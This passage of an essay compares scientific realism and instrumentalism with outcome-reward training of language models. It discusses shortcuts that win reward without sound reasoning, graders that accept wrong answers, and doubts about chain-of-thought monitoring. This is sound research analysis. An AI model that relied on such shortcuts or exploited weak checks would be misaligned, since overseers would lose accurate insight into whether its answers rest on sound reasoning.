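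According to Kok Yong Lee, the realist and selectionist explanations of scientific success complement each other. Elephants have long trunks because of their genes, and also because elephants with shorter trunks left fewer descendants. Similarly, selection would explain how we came to have successful theories, and truth would be the mechanism that makes them succeed. *The Realist and Selectionist Explanations for the Success of Science* objects that this assumes the realist explanation is correct. Nobody would say that Zeus's anger complements the atmospheric explanation of lightning. The objection is sound, but it applies only to the claim that truth is the mechanism. Each successful theory must still have some feature that makes its predictions correct, and selection does not identify that feature.

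The same point applies directly to language models. A trained model gives many correct answers because training rewarded them, but, as in the 16/64 example, this doesn't explain how the model reached any particular answer. The selectionist explanation therefore removes one reason for thinking the model's reasoning must be good, though it isn't evidence that the reasoning is bad.

An opponent of realism can also try to answer the question about particular theories. *An Antirealist Explanation of the Success of Science* (Stanford 2000) proposes that a false theory succeeds because its predictions are similar to those of the true theory, whatever that theory is. Musgrave finds this explanation inadequate. He argues that Ptolemy's predictions resemble Copernicus's because part of Ptolemy's theory matches part of Copernicus's in content, and that we discover this only by comparing the details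 of the two theories.

### Unconceived alternatives

Selection can only choose among the candidates it is given. A training run cannot reinforce a solution the model never writes, just as scientists cannot adopt a theory nobody has thought of. Kyle Stanford based his "new induction" on this limit in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006).

Scientists often support a theory by eliminating its rivals. This works well if the true theory is among those they consider. Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that their evidence supported just as well and that later scientists accepted. In the 18th century, for instance, scientists accepted Newton's theory of gravity without considering general relativity, because nobody had thought of it. If Stanford is right about this pattern, today's scientists are probably also overlooking serious alternatives.

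The argument concerns how well theorists can imagine every possibility, so it does not require present theories to resemble old ones in content or in quality of evidence. This makes it harder to answer by pointing to the strength of today's evidence, since that evidence might support an unconceived theory equally well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the new induction still needs support from the old one. If later theories keep most of what earlier ones got right, theories we have not yet conceived may refine our present picture rather than overturn it.

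An AI model that solves hard problems may likewise be using a shortcut that nobody has thought of, which would produce the same scores as sound reasoning. People can easily make the mistake of concluding that the model must be reasoning soundly because they can't think of another explanation.

### Evolution and accurate perception

Biologists and psychologists ask a similar question about the senses, which is whether natural selection favours accurate perception. Prakash, Hoffman and colleagues (2021) argue in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* that accurate perception usually does not help animals survive and reproduce.

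Suppose an animal needs moderately salty water and can see only two colours. It might see less salty water as blue and saltier water as red. The colours tell it something true about the amount of salt, but each covers both good and bad water. Another animal sees moderately salty water as blue and all other water as red. It cannot tell too little salt from too much, but it always knows what to drink, so its descendants will replace those of the first animal.

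The theorem compares two strategies for using a sensation. An animal using the "truth" strategy works out the most probable state of the world and acts as if it were the actual one. An animal using the "fitness" strategy averages the payoff over all the states that could have caused the sensation. Suppose that some berries have a 60% chance of being worth 10 points and a 40% chance of being worthless, while some leaves are certain to be worth 8. With the truth strategy, the animal assumes the berries are worth 10 and chooses them. With the fitness strategy, it values the berries at 6 on average and chooses the leaves. If an animal can have n different sensations, the fitness strategy does strictly better with a probability of at least (n − 3) ÷ (n − 1), which is 90% for 21 sensations.

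That probability is taken over all possible ways of assigning payoffs to states of the world, including completely disorderly ones. Real payoffs often follow the world's structure. Being a little closer to a cliff edge is usually a little more dangerous, so an animal that perceives distance accurately also learns something about danger. The contest also favors the fitness strategy, which needs accurate probabilities for the states of the world to compute its average, while the truth strategy discards its uncertainty. An animal with an accurate picture of the world, including how unsure it should be, could choose the leaves too.

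Berke and colleagues (2022) questioned another assumption, that an animal has only one goal. In *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, they ran evolutionary simulations in which an animal's goals varied while its way of perceiving stayed fixed. Selection favoured accurate perception as the number of goals grew. The salty water example shows why. If an animal later needs very salty water for something other than drinking, colours that mark only what is good to drink are of little use to it. Colours that track the amount of salt can serve both purposes.

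So whether selection favours accuracy depends on what it selects for. A single fixed payoff can favour a representation suited only to that payoff, while varied payoffs put such specialised representations at a greater disadvantage. It is reasonable to expect a similar difference between training on one narrow kind of problem and training on many, though simulated animals are only weak evidence about language models.

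### Believing only part of a theory

Realists can answer the case of Fresnel well by arguing that he was right about a great deal. Selective realists say we should believe only the parts of a theory that were responsible for its success, and they hope to show that scientists kept those parts when they abandoned the rest.

At a physics congress in 1900, Henri Poincaré suggested a way to separate what a discarded theory got right from what it got wrong. Fresnel's equations for reflected light also follow from Maxwell's theory, although Maxwell gave a completely different account of what vibrates. Poincaré concluded that the equations describe real relations between things whose nature we cannot know. John Worrall revived this idea in 1989, and it is now called structural realism. On this view, Fresnel's predictions came true because he was right about the structure of light, even though he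 was wrong about what light is.

The view that we should believe only in structure is hard to state precisely. One proposal, which goes back to Frank Ramsey, replaces every term for something unobservable with "something". A claim about the aether becomes the claim that something stands in certain relations and produces certain observations. The mathematician Max Newman had already found the flaw in 1928. Given enough objects, some way of relating them always fits the description. So if the theory's observable predictions are correct, the claim about structure is almost automatically true and adds very little to them.

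Philip Kitcher and Stathis Psillos distinguish the parts of a theory that are needed for its successful predictions from the parts that are not. Psillos argues that scientists could derive the caloric theory's successful predictions without assuming that heat is a material substance. Vickers later proposed a similar test, under which a hypothesis does not deserve belief if it contributes to a prediction only by implying a weaker claim that would have been enough. Fresnel believed that light is a wave in an elastic medium, the aether, but deriving the bright spot requires only the weaker claim that light is a wave, so the aether hypothesis fails the test.

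Vickers himself saw that the test may remove too much. The prediction may need only the mathematics of waves, in which case even "light is a wave" is more than we should believe, and selective realism becomes structural realism. Dana Tulodziecki, among others, objects on historical grounds, arguing that the test cannot deal with the 19th-century theory that bad air causes disease.

Stanford objects that realists can identify only in hindsight which parts of a theory produced its success. They check which of Fresnel's claims survive in modern physics, then conclude both that those claims were true and that they produced his success. The two judgements are bound to agree because both are based on what we believe now. And if nobody can identify the parts behind a theory's success before the theory is replaced, we can't use selective realism to decide which parts of today's theories to believe.

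Psillos replies that we can analyse why a theory succeeded without knowing what will replace it. Newton's law of gravity accounted for 531 of the roughly 574 arcseconds by which Mercury's orbit turns each century. Physicists knew this, and knew which part of the theory was responsible, before Einstein explained the remainder. Einstein made sure his own theory yielded Newton's law as an approximation.

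That example shows that it can be done, at least for an equation that people use directly to calculate. Maxwell's confidence in the aether suggests that it is much harder for claims about what the world is made of. He understood the theory of light as well as anyone alive, and he would not have counted the aether among its idle parts. With a language model, researchers can at least run an experiment by deleting or altering a written step and seeing whether the answer changes.

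## The case that reliable answers are enough

Realists and their critics disagree about whether a successful theory is probably true. Instrumentalists hold that a theory can be a good tool whether or not it is true. Fresnel's aether is not a problem for them, because his equation still gives the right amount of reflected light. Instrumentalism has had very different defenders, who did not all deny the same things.

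### Duhem, van Fraassen and Friedman

In 1906 the French physicist Pierre Duhem divided scientific theories into two parts. The representative part consists of experimental laws and the mathematics that organises them. The explanatory part is meant to describe the reality behind those laws, for example with a mechanical model of the aether. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Duhem used the history of optics and mechanics to argue that when scientists abandon a theory, they keep much or all of the representative part and drop the explanatory part.

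Duhem denied that science can know what hidden things are like in themselves, but not that it can discover how they are related. He thought science aims at a "natural classification", in which the relations between phenomena correspond to real relations between things, and he took successful novel predictions as a sign of one. So he would have had reason to treat the bright spot in the middle of a shadow as evidence that Fresnel's mathematics had captured something real. His position is closer to Poincaré's than to the view that only prediction matters.

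Bas van Fraassen, who proposed the selectionist explanation of success, called his position constructive empiricism. In *The Scientific Image* he holds that science aims at theories that are empirically adequate, meaning that all their claims about observable things are true. Accepting a theory requires believing only that it is empirically adequate. Van Fraassen takes talk of electrons literally, so a theory of electrons is either right or wrong about them, whereas some earlier instrumentalists had treated such talk as a calculating device that was neither true nor false. He does not deny that electrons exist, but he holds that people can do science without believing in them.

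Even the modest belief that a theory is empirically adequate goes far beyond the evidence, because the theory must be right about every observable event, past and future, including those that nobody will ever observe.

In his 1953 essay *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, the economist Milton Friedman argued that economists should judge a theory by how well it predicts what it is meant to explain, not by whether its assumptions are realistic. We can predict an expert billiards player's shots by assuming that he plays as if he had solved the equations of motion, although he hasn't. Friedman thought economists could likewise assume that firms act as if they calculated how to maximise their profits, partly because firms that come nowhere near maximising them tend to go out of business.

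Friedman held that a false assumption does not count against a theory that predicts well. Van Fraassen's standard is stricter here. Anyone can observe whether managers make such calculations, so a theory with the false assumption that they do would not be empirically adequate. Friedman's version is the closest of the three to an outcome reward.

The history of atoms is awkward for all instrumentalists. In the late 19th century, many physicists thought that equations were the real product of science and that hypotheses about atoms were temporary aids to be discarded afterwards. Ludwig Boltzmann objected that nobody could construct those equations without assuming something like atoms. He added that any reason past theory changes give to distrust hypotheses applies to equations too. Albert Einstein and Jean Perrin then explained Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a liquid,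 by the impacts of atoms, and leading sceptics accepted atoms one after another. An instrumentalist can answer that atoms had simply proved useful, but a physicist who regarded them as temporary aids would have had little reason to try to weigh them.

### Prediction without a theory

Older instrumentalists still needed theories because they had no other way to get good predictions. Machine learning now offers another way. Hooker and Hooker (2017), in *Machine Learning and the Future of Realism*, call its outputs "naked predictions", numbers with no account of what lies behind them. They ask whether science needs anything else, and they say any further aim must add something that prediction does not already provide.

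Most of the advantages usually claimed for a true theory add little in practice if a machine already predicts reliably. A law of gravity worked out for our solar system also applies to any other, but a machine that predicted the motions in each would be just as useful for practical purposes. We can also use a theory to work out what could happen and what must happen. This helps people make predictions, but it is unnecessary for a machine that predicts accurately without it.

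Hooker and Hooker still see two reasons to want more than reliable answers. They suspect that learned correlations may not capture how some systems change their behaviour abruptly after a tiny change in conditions. They also think that people value knowing what kind of world they live in, apart from any use, and they consider this a compelling defence of realism. They imagine Newton feeding astronomical data to a learning machine. Instead of the inverse-square law, he might get hundreds of pages of numerical relationships that the machine could use to make predictions but he could not understand.

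For language models, the instrumentalist position is that the chain of thought is a tool for reaching answers, and that nothing is lost if it is not valid reasoning. *State over Tokens* (2025) suggests how invalid reasoning could still help. A model produces text through many separate rounds of computation, and the text carries the state of the process from one round to the next. The words could carry that state without meaning to the model what they mean to an English reader, just as a knot in a handkerchief can remind its owner to buy milk though nobody else could read "milk" in it.

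### Training on the wrong working

The main evidence for this position comes from a group at Arizona State University that includes Karthik Valmeekam, Kaya Stechly and Subbarao Kambhampati. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. A model reads a description of the maze and writes a list of moves, which is correct if it leads from start to goal without passing through a wall.

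Before answering, the model writes a trace, which records a search for the path. The training traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm. A* scores each cell it might explore next and picks the one with the lowest score. The score is the number of steps taken to reach the cell plus the number that would remain if there were no walls. For example, a cell 3 steps from the start that lies 4 columns and 2 rows from the goal scores 3 + 6 = 9. Because A* has exact rules, the researchers could write a program that replays a trace and rejects it at the first step that breaks them, but no comparable program exists for reasoning in ordinary English.

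One model learned from 500,000 mazes, each with its correct path and a correct trace, which is the record of a search through the maze. A second learned from the same data with the traces shuffled, so that each maze came with its correct path but another maze's trace. A third learned from the paths alone. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 new mazes of each kind that each model solved. All three had trained only on the kind in the first row.

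| Test mazes | Paths only | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random mazes without loops | 10.0 | 79.9 | 83.3 |
| Mazes with many short dead ends | 6.9 | 83.2 | 85.0 |
| Mazes with long corridors | 0.0 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| Cave-like spaces with loops | 0.1 | 0.0 | 11.7 |
| Randomly placed walls | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

Writing a trace helped a lot, but it made little difference whether the trace had anything to do with the maze. The model trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace. In a second set of models, trained on mazes with randomly placed walls, the model trained on swapped traces solved 89.1% of new mazes of that kind, while the one trained on normal traces solved 56.2%. On the cave-like spaces, they solved 95.4% and 62.1%, respectively.

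Consistency seems to matter more than correctness. In a smaller training set, accuracy fell as more of the traces were swapped, then recovered as the swapped share approached 100%.

The group then continued the training with reinforcement learning. The swapped-trace model in the table rose from 83.3% to 99.5% on its own kind of maze, and the correct-trace model from 79.9% to 89.6%. The correct-trace model trained on randomly placed walls also improved, from 56.2% to 89.1%, but its written reasoning got worse, with the share of its correct answers that followed a valid trace falling from 81% to 43%.

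Valmeekam and colleagues also argue that correct answers and valid traces are only loosely connected in models trained on correct traces. That seems too strong for familiar mazes, where 97.7% of the first model's correct answers followed a valid trace. The connection was weaker in a separate test on mazes that needed longer searches than any in training, where only about half of the correct answers had a valid trace.

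These results show that a trace can be useful without being sound, at least in this setting. The models had about 380 million weights, which is tiny by current standards, and were trained only on mazes. The researchers report largely consistent results from a pretrained model with 8 billion weights, but warn that these are harder to interpret because the model's earlier training is unknown. They also do not know why irrelevant traces help. They speculate that the extra text works as an addition to the question that makes a good answer more likely, whether or not a person can understand it.

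The maze models could evidently find paths without relying on the search they wrote down. However, a model that multiplies two long numbers by writing out partial products and then adding them depends on those products being right. Valmeekam and colleagues claim only that intermediate text need not have a meaning people can read, not that it can't have one.

### Mathematics with a proof checker

Mathematics looks like an ideal case for the instrumentalist, because a program can verify a proof regardless of how it was found. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. The exponent measures how quickly the work of multiplying two matrices, or square grids of numbers, grows with their size. Doubling the number of rows and columns multiplies the work by 8 with the schoolbook method, which has an exponent of 3, and by about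 4.8 with an exponent of 9/4. Decades of research had brought the best known exponent down to about 2.371, and many researchers expected the true value to be 2 (Maier, 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*).

OpenAI also wrote the result in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step of a proof. For *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge*, Go Check Yourself (2026) rebuilt the 257,771-line formal proof. Two separate checking programs accepted it and showed that it relied only on Lean's three standard axioms.

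Even if the model's chain of thought had been full of nonsense, the theorem would be just as certain, as long as the Lean statement means what mathematicians take it to mean. But the programs accepted a sound argument, whereas a check of only the final number would have accepted a lucky guess of 9/4. So the example supports only the narrower claim that it doesn't matter how a model finds a proof if the proof itself is sound.

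Many mathematicians also want more than certainty. In the declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, accept that language models can now solve major open problems in many areas. But they argue that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of understanding. More than 7,000 people signed the declaration within a week.

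According to the declaration, a solution to a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new ideas. Other mathematicians would then discuss and simplify those ideas, ideally until a student could learn them from a textbook. If a machine produces solutions faster than anyone can absorb them, a solution no longer shows that mathematicians have done this work or will do it. An outcome reward has a similar problem, because it also uses a result as a proxy for something harder to measure.

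Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, declined to sign the letter. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) describes a spectrum of mathematicians, from those who solve problems in order to understand to those who seek understanding in order to solve problems. He does not want to tell the second group that their attitude is wrong. But he agrees that people learn from working on a problem whether or not they solve it. As a boy, he tried and failed to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but he discovered a pattern in the differences between successive powers and understood it better because he had found it himself.

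Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, comes closer to plain instrumentalism. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury" and notes that mathematicians routinely use theorems they have not fully understood. M. Levent Doğan, who wrote the other response, agrees with the medallists that understanding is the goal, but notes that universities have long rewarded people for the number of papers they publish. He finds it strange to blame machines for being good at what universities reward.

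The matrix proof suggests that understanding has practical uses too. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, relays a *New Scientist* report about two outside researchers, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams, who read the paper after its release. They noticed that one of its intermediate steps was a major result in its own right. It implies that any circuit for deciding whether a list contains repeats must grow faster than the list does, a kind of bound researchers had sought since the 1970s. OpenAI had not pointed this out. Lean had confirmed the theorem it was given, but noticing the further result took readers who understood the argument.

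People also learned something from OpenAI's earlier proof, released in October, that the exponent is at most 9/4. Within a month, Shpilka had written it up for other researchers in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (2026). Three others found that no argument of the same kind could give a value below 9/4, as Maier recounts. They found this limit weeks before OpenAI proved that no method could do better.

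An instrumentalist can reasonably reply that all of this counts as more useful results, which a program can also check. But this reply implies that a proof is useful partly because its argument is readable.

### Answers nobody has checked

People usually want a model to answer questions they can't already answer, so its record on checked answers has to be evidence about unchecked ones. The philosopher Daniel Hausman raised this problem for Friedman. He compared Friedman's argument to telling a used-car buyer that only performance matters, so a test drive is enough and there is no need to look under the hood. That would be good advice if the test drive covered every future journey, but it covers only a few miles, so the state of the engine is useful evidence about the rest.

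One of the maze models illustrates the risk. It was trained on random mazes, and it found a correct path in only 5 of 100 grids with no obstacles between start and goal.

In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) now assumes that any mathematical proof coming directly from OpenAI or Anthropic is correct unless he learns otherwise, because the companies have repeatedly backed their results with Lean proofs. Their good record makes this a sensible inference. But in October OpenAI withdrew three algebraic geometry manuscripts after someone found a sign error, and none of the three had a Lean proof. The companies' record with Lean proofs is weaker evidence about results that haven't been checked this way.

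Instrumentalists can reply that everyone has to generalise from the cases they have seen. A realist who infers that a theory is true, and then that its next prediction will be right, takes a larger step than someone who infers only that a reliable method will stay reliable. Instrumentalists can also recommend testing a model under the conditions in which people will use it, and checking individual answers wherever possible.

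Scientists can also treat an unchecked answer as a suggestion. Curtis-Trudel, Roe and Voudouris (2025), in *How deep learning can justify pursuit, and why it matters*, distinguish accepting an idea from pursuing it, which requires much less evidence. An idea is worth pursuing when what scientists can expect to learn outweighs the time and money they expect to spend. By this standard, a laboratory might reasonably test a protein structure from AlphaFold that is probably wrong, if the test is cheap and a correct structure would be valuable. Curtis-Trudel and colleagues also warn that predictions that take little time or money to produce can make ideas look more worth pursuing than they are.

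This reply works well in a laboratory, where researchers test an answer before anyone relies on it. It helps less when someone must act on an answer at once or faces conditions that nobody has tested. In those cases, knowing how the model reached its answer would be valuable, as Hausman's comparison suggests, but this is often hard to find out.

### Reasons people rely on

People also read the stated reasons to decide whether to believe an answer. An engineer who sees that a model's calculation leaves out the weight of the roof will reject the result even if she doesn't know the right one. But if the written steps can be invalid or unrelated to the answer, she may reject good answers and, more dangerously, accept bad ones that come with persuasive reasons.

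Valmeekam and colleagues reply that people should not use intermediate text this way. They recommend verifying a model's answers with something other than the model itself, and they doubt that monitoring chains of thought is a safe way to supervise models in critical settings. *Position* (2025), which argues against treating intermediate text as a record of thinking, notes that some commercial models show users only a summary of that text.

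That advice is easy to follow for a maze, because anyone can trace the proposed path. It is much harder to follow for the equation whose answer was 117. Without an answer key, a reader can check almost nothing from the number alone, but the steps let her confirm the factors, the two counts and the subtraction. She needs those steps to be sound, whether or not they show how the model reached its answer. An instrumentalist can accept this by treating the written solution as part of the output that has to be reliable, although an outcome reward does not require the solution to be reliable.

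## Whether rewarding correct answers favours sound reasoning

Rewarding correct answers may favour sound reasoning even though it does not require it. Sound solutions usually reach the right answer more often than unsound ones, so the reward should reinforce them more often too. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) formalised this idea as a theorem in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*.

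### The theorem

The theorem concerns GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model. GRPO turns the comparison between each solution and its group into a number called the "advantage":

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of how much they vary. For the earlier group that scored 1, 0, 0 and 1, σ is 0.5, so each correct solution has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. The weights then change in proportion to

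the group's average of [advantage × ∇ log P(solution)]

where ∇ log P(solution) is the direction in which to adjust the weights to make that solution more probable. GRPO also limits the size of each change, which the theorem ignores.

Suppose that a share p of the model's solutions to a question are sound. A sound solution reaches the right answer with probability α, and an unsound one with probability β. The average reward is then

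μ = pα + (1 − p)β

A sound solution earns α on average. Its expected lead over the group is α − μ, which simplifies to (1 − p)(α − β). An unsound solution earns β on average, and β − μ simplifies to −p(α − β). Dividing both by σ gives the theorem:

expected advantage of a sound solution = (1 − p)(α − β) ÷ σ

expected advantage of an unsound solution = −p(α − β) ÷ σ

As long as α is greater than β, sound solutions have a positive expected advantage and unsound ones a negative one, so training makes sound solutions more common. For example, if p is 0.3, α is 0.6 and β is 0.2, then μ is 0.32, σ is about 0.47, and the expected advantage is about +0.60 for sound solutions and −0.26 for unsound ones.

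α and β correspond to the success rates of true and false theories in the no-miracles argument. Unlike that argument, the theorem needs no base rate. It holds for any p between 0 and 1, because it concerns only the direction in which p changes. A model with only 2% sound solutions will still move towards soundness, even if most of its correct answers come from unsound ones.

The proof assumes that groups are large enough for their averages to be close to the expected values. Wen and colleagues also acknowledge that α may not exceed β on every question. A base model, which has not yet had this kind of training, may have learned mistaken habits from its training text that happen to give the right answer, and rewarding the answer would reinforce those habits.

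The algebra gives a positive expected advantage to solutions with any property that makes a correct answer more likely, not just sound logic. Wen and colleagues use this to explain why solutions grow longer during training, replacing "sound" and "unsound" with "long" and "short". The argument also applies to solutions that use a shortcut, provided that the shortcut succeeds more often than the model's other solutions.

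### When a shortcut overtakes sound reasoning

Wen and colleagues expect α to rise and β to fall during training, which would widen the gap between them. But β is an average over every kind of unsound solution, and training also selects among those kinds. The following calculation, which is not in their paper, uses made-up numbers to show how β can rise above α.

Suppose that 30% of a model's solutions are sound and succeed 60% of the time, because long derivations leave many chances for error. Another 10% use a shortcut that succeeds 80% of the time. The remaining 60% are unsound in other ways and succeed 10% of the time. So α is 0.6 and β is (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1) ÷ 0.7, or 0.2. The theorem correctly implies that sound solutions will gain, with an advantage of +0.60, but the shortcut's advantage is larger, at +1.03. The table assumes that success rates stay fixed and that each kind of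 solution grows or shrinks at a rate proportional to its advantage.

| Point in training | Sound | Shortcut | Other unsound | β | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30% | 10% | 60% | 0.20 | 32% |
| Early | 45% | 22% | 33% | 0.38 | 48% |
| Sound solutions at their peak | 50% | 36% | 14% | 0.60 | 60% |
| Later | 30% | 70% | under 1% | 0.80 | 74% |
| Eventually | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.80 | 80% |

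Sound solutions become more common at first because they replace hopeless ones. Once the shortcut makes up about 71% of unsound solutions, β exceeds α, and sound solutions start to decline. Accuracy rises throughout, so anyone who tracked only accuracy would see steady improvement. When accuracy reaches 74%, sound solutions are only as common as they were at the start, and they account for 24% of correct answers, down from 56%.

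The theorem holds at every point in this example, but it compares sound solutions with the average unsound one. In the long run, sound solutions have to do better than the best shortcut the model can produce. The example also simplifies real training, where a model may get better at carrying out sound derivations, which raises α, and a shortcut that works on one kind of question may fail on the next. The example therefore shows only that training can favour sound reasoning at first without favouring it in the end.

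If sound solutions and the shortcut both always succeeded, they would have the same advantage in every round, so the reward would favour neither. Training would remove the other solutions but would tend to leave these two in their original ratio of three to one. Every solution would then receive a reward of 1, and learning would stop. How much of the final model's reasoning was sound would depend on how often it used each method before training and on chance.

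β also depends on the form of the question, because guessing succeeds more often on a multiple-choice question than on an AIME problem. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026; RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards) treats the success of flawed reasoning as a mixture of random guessing and a systematic preference for the right option. Adding wrong options makes guessing less successful, and making them tempting makes flawed reasoning more likely to lead to a wrong answer.

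Experiments on wrong answers that pass a check show a pattern similar to the one in the table. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports that the damage in one controlled experiment depended on a trick's advantage multiplied by how often the model already used it.

### Whether training adds to what the base model can do

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that training only changes how often a model uses methods it already has. If so, training could make sound reasoning more common without teaching any new reasoning.

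Their measure, pass@k, counts a question as solved if at least one of k attempts gives the right answer, so even rare successes count. A model with a 1% chance of success per attempt has about a 92% chance of solving the question in 256 attempts.

Yue and colleagues found that trained models beat their base models on single attempts, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark when given tens or hundreds of attempts. At 128 attempts, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the questions in Minerva, a mathematics and science benchmark, than its trained version did. In one training run, accuracy on single attempts at the training questions rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of questions solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell. Of the 2024 AIME questions a trained model could solve, its base model could also solve nearly all.

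One study concludes that the trained model's reasoning was already available in the base model. Part of the evidence is that the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, but that test covered only two questions. By contrast, distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one, let a model solve questions that its base model could not.

Later work points to a similar conclusion. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training changes a model's outputs but not how the model internally represents arithmetic errors. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reports that several groups have found that training mainly affects a few decision points in a solution, and that inserting the trained model's choices at those points recovers most of its accuracy. But the same paper says researchers still debate whether training teaches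 new abilities. Yue and colleagues studied open models with at most 32 billion weights and did not settle whether much longer training would give a different result.

None of this contradicts the theorem, which is also about the share of solutions that are sound. A model that moves from 30% sound solutions to 50% is only doing more often what it could already do. The two papers disagree about why base models outperform trained ones when both get many attempts.

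### Counting only sound solutions

Wen and colleagues think the base models' wins are partly luck. On the AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, random guessing would hit the right answer within 1,024 tries about 64% of the time. They also give examples of base models that reached correct answers through bad reasoning. In one, the model wrongly assumed that a rhombus was a square, placed a point of the figure where it could not be, and still got the correct answer, 480.

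Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if the answer is correct and a judge accepts the chain of thought. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version of it that other researchers had trained with a variant of GRPO. On ordinary pass@k the base model caught up, as Yue and colleagues had found. On CoT-Pass@K the trained model stayed clearly ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, even at 1,024 attempts. The 2025 result is more persuasive because those questions appeared after the base model's training data ended. The gap was much smaller on two easier benchmarks, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva.

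Yue and colleagues had already checked for lucky guesses by reading solutions to the hardest questions the models could still solve in GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems. Of the 25 questions the base model answered correctly, 24 had at least one valid solution, compared with 23 of 25 for the trained model. On hard AIME questions, the figures were 5 of 6 for the base model and 4 of 6 for the trained model. These samples are small, but human readers judged the solutions. They also found the same crossover in programming, where guessing a program that passes every test is close to impossible. Luck therefore can't explain all of the base models' wins.

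Wen and colleagues had too many solutions to read by hand, so they used a language model with 8 billion weights as the judge. It assessed each solution three times, and the researchers checked its verdicts on some of the hardest questions themselves. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) later tested this judge on 720 correct solutions and on altered copies of them. It accepted 90% of the originals, 92% of the copies with a number changed in the middle of the reasoning, and 71% of the copies with only the final answer changed to a wrong one.

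Two larger judges were better at catching wrong answers but no better at catching the altered number. They were also more likely to accept a wrong answer if the researchers had inserted it throughout the reasoning to make the solution consistent. This suggests they mostly checked whether the reasoning matched the answer.

The audit seriously weakens the case for CoT-Pass@K as a measure of soundness, but it does not show that Wen and colleagues' gap was an accident. A single altered number may look like a typing slip in an otherwise good argument, which is a milder fault than treating a rhombus as a square. The judges also rejected many more correct answers from older models than from newer ones, so they were responding to some difference between the solutions, which might have been soundness or might have been how complete and tidy they looked. With 64 attempts, counting only correct answers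 with approved reasoning lowered the older models' scores by 19.7 points on average and the newer models' by 4.1, so the measure adds little to pass@k for newer models.

Wen and colleagues also tracked the soundness of reasoning during their own training run. Among correct answers, the share with reasoning the judge accepted rose from the start, as the theorem predicts. On easy questions, however, the model eventually answered nearly everything correctly while a substantial fraction of its solutions still contained flaws. We would expect this from a tie, though the same doubts about the judge apply to this finding.

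Other experiments had mixed results. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *Local Coherence or Global Validity?*, found that training a very small model on GSM8K reduced the errors in individual steps. However, they warn that steps can fit together without forming a valid argument, and their judge classified only 57.8% of a set of human-labelled examples correctly. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) reports a less favourable result for models that answer questions about images. Rewarding only the answer raised accuracy, but the share of answers that were both correct and supported by consistent reasoning did not change, so the extra correct answers came with reasoning that did not support them, much as in the later rows of the table.

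### Rare solutions and small samples

The theorem assumes large groups, but in practice groups are often as small as eight solutions. In *F-GRPO*, Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026) worked out how small groups affect correct solutions that the model rarely writes.

Suppose that a model answers a question correctly with probability μ, and that a rare correct method accounts for τ of that probability. In a group of N solutions, the chance that the model learns something from the group without the rare method appearing in it is

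(1 − τ)^N − (μ − τ)^N − (1 − μ)^N

The first term is the chance that the rare method is absent. The other two subtract the cases where every solution is right or every solution is wrong, since those groups provide no training signal. If μ is 0.5 and τ is 0.05, the result is 45% for groups of 2, 66% for groups of 8 and 19% for groups of 32. The risk is highest for medium-sized groups because very small groups often provide no signal and large ones usually include the rare method.

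When a group contains only the common correct method, the update makes that method more probable. Because probabilities must add up to 1, this can make the rare correct method less probable. The total probability of a correct answer can therefore rise while a correct method disappears.

Plyusov and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion weights, on mathematics:

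| Solutions per group | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, no training | 10.9% | 70.5% |
| 2 | 36.2% | 75.0% |
| 8 | 37.3% | 64.1% |
| 32 | 39.2% | 70.1% |
| 8, with their correction | 38.6% | 70.3% |

Their correction gives less weight to questions the model already usually answers correctly. It brought pass@256 back to about the base model's level without extra computation. This suggests that some of the narrowing Yue and colleagues observed comes from avoidable choices in how researchers run the training. The result doesn't show that the correction taught the model new methods.

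Ties in reward are also more harmful when groups are small. If a common shortcut and a rare sound method both always give the right answer, they earn the same reward, but the shortcut appears in far more groups. Training could then eliminate the sound method.

### Rewards that carry no information

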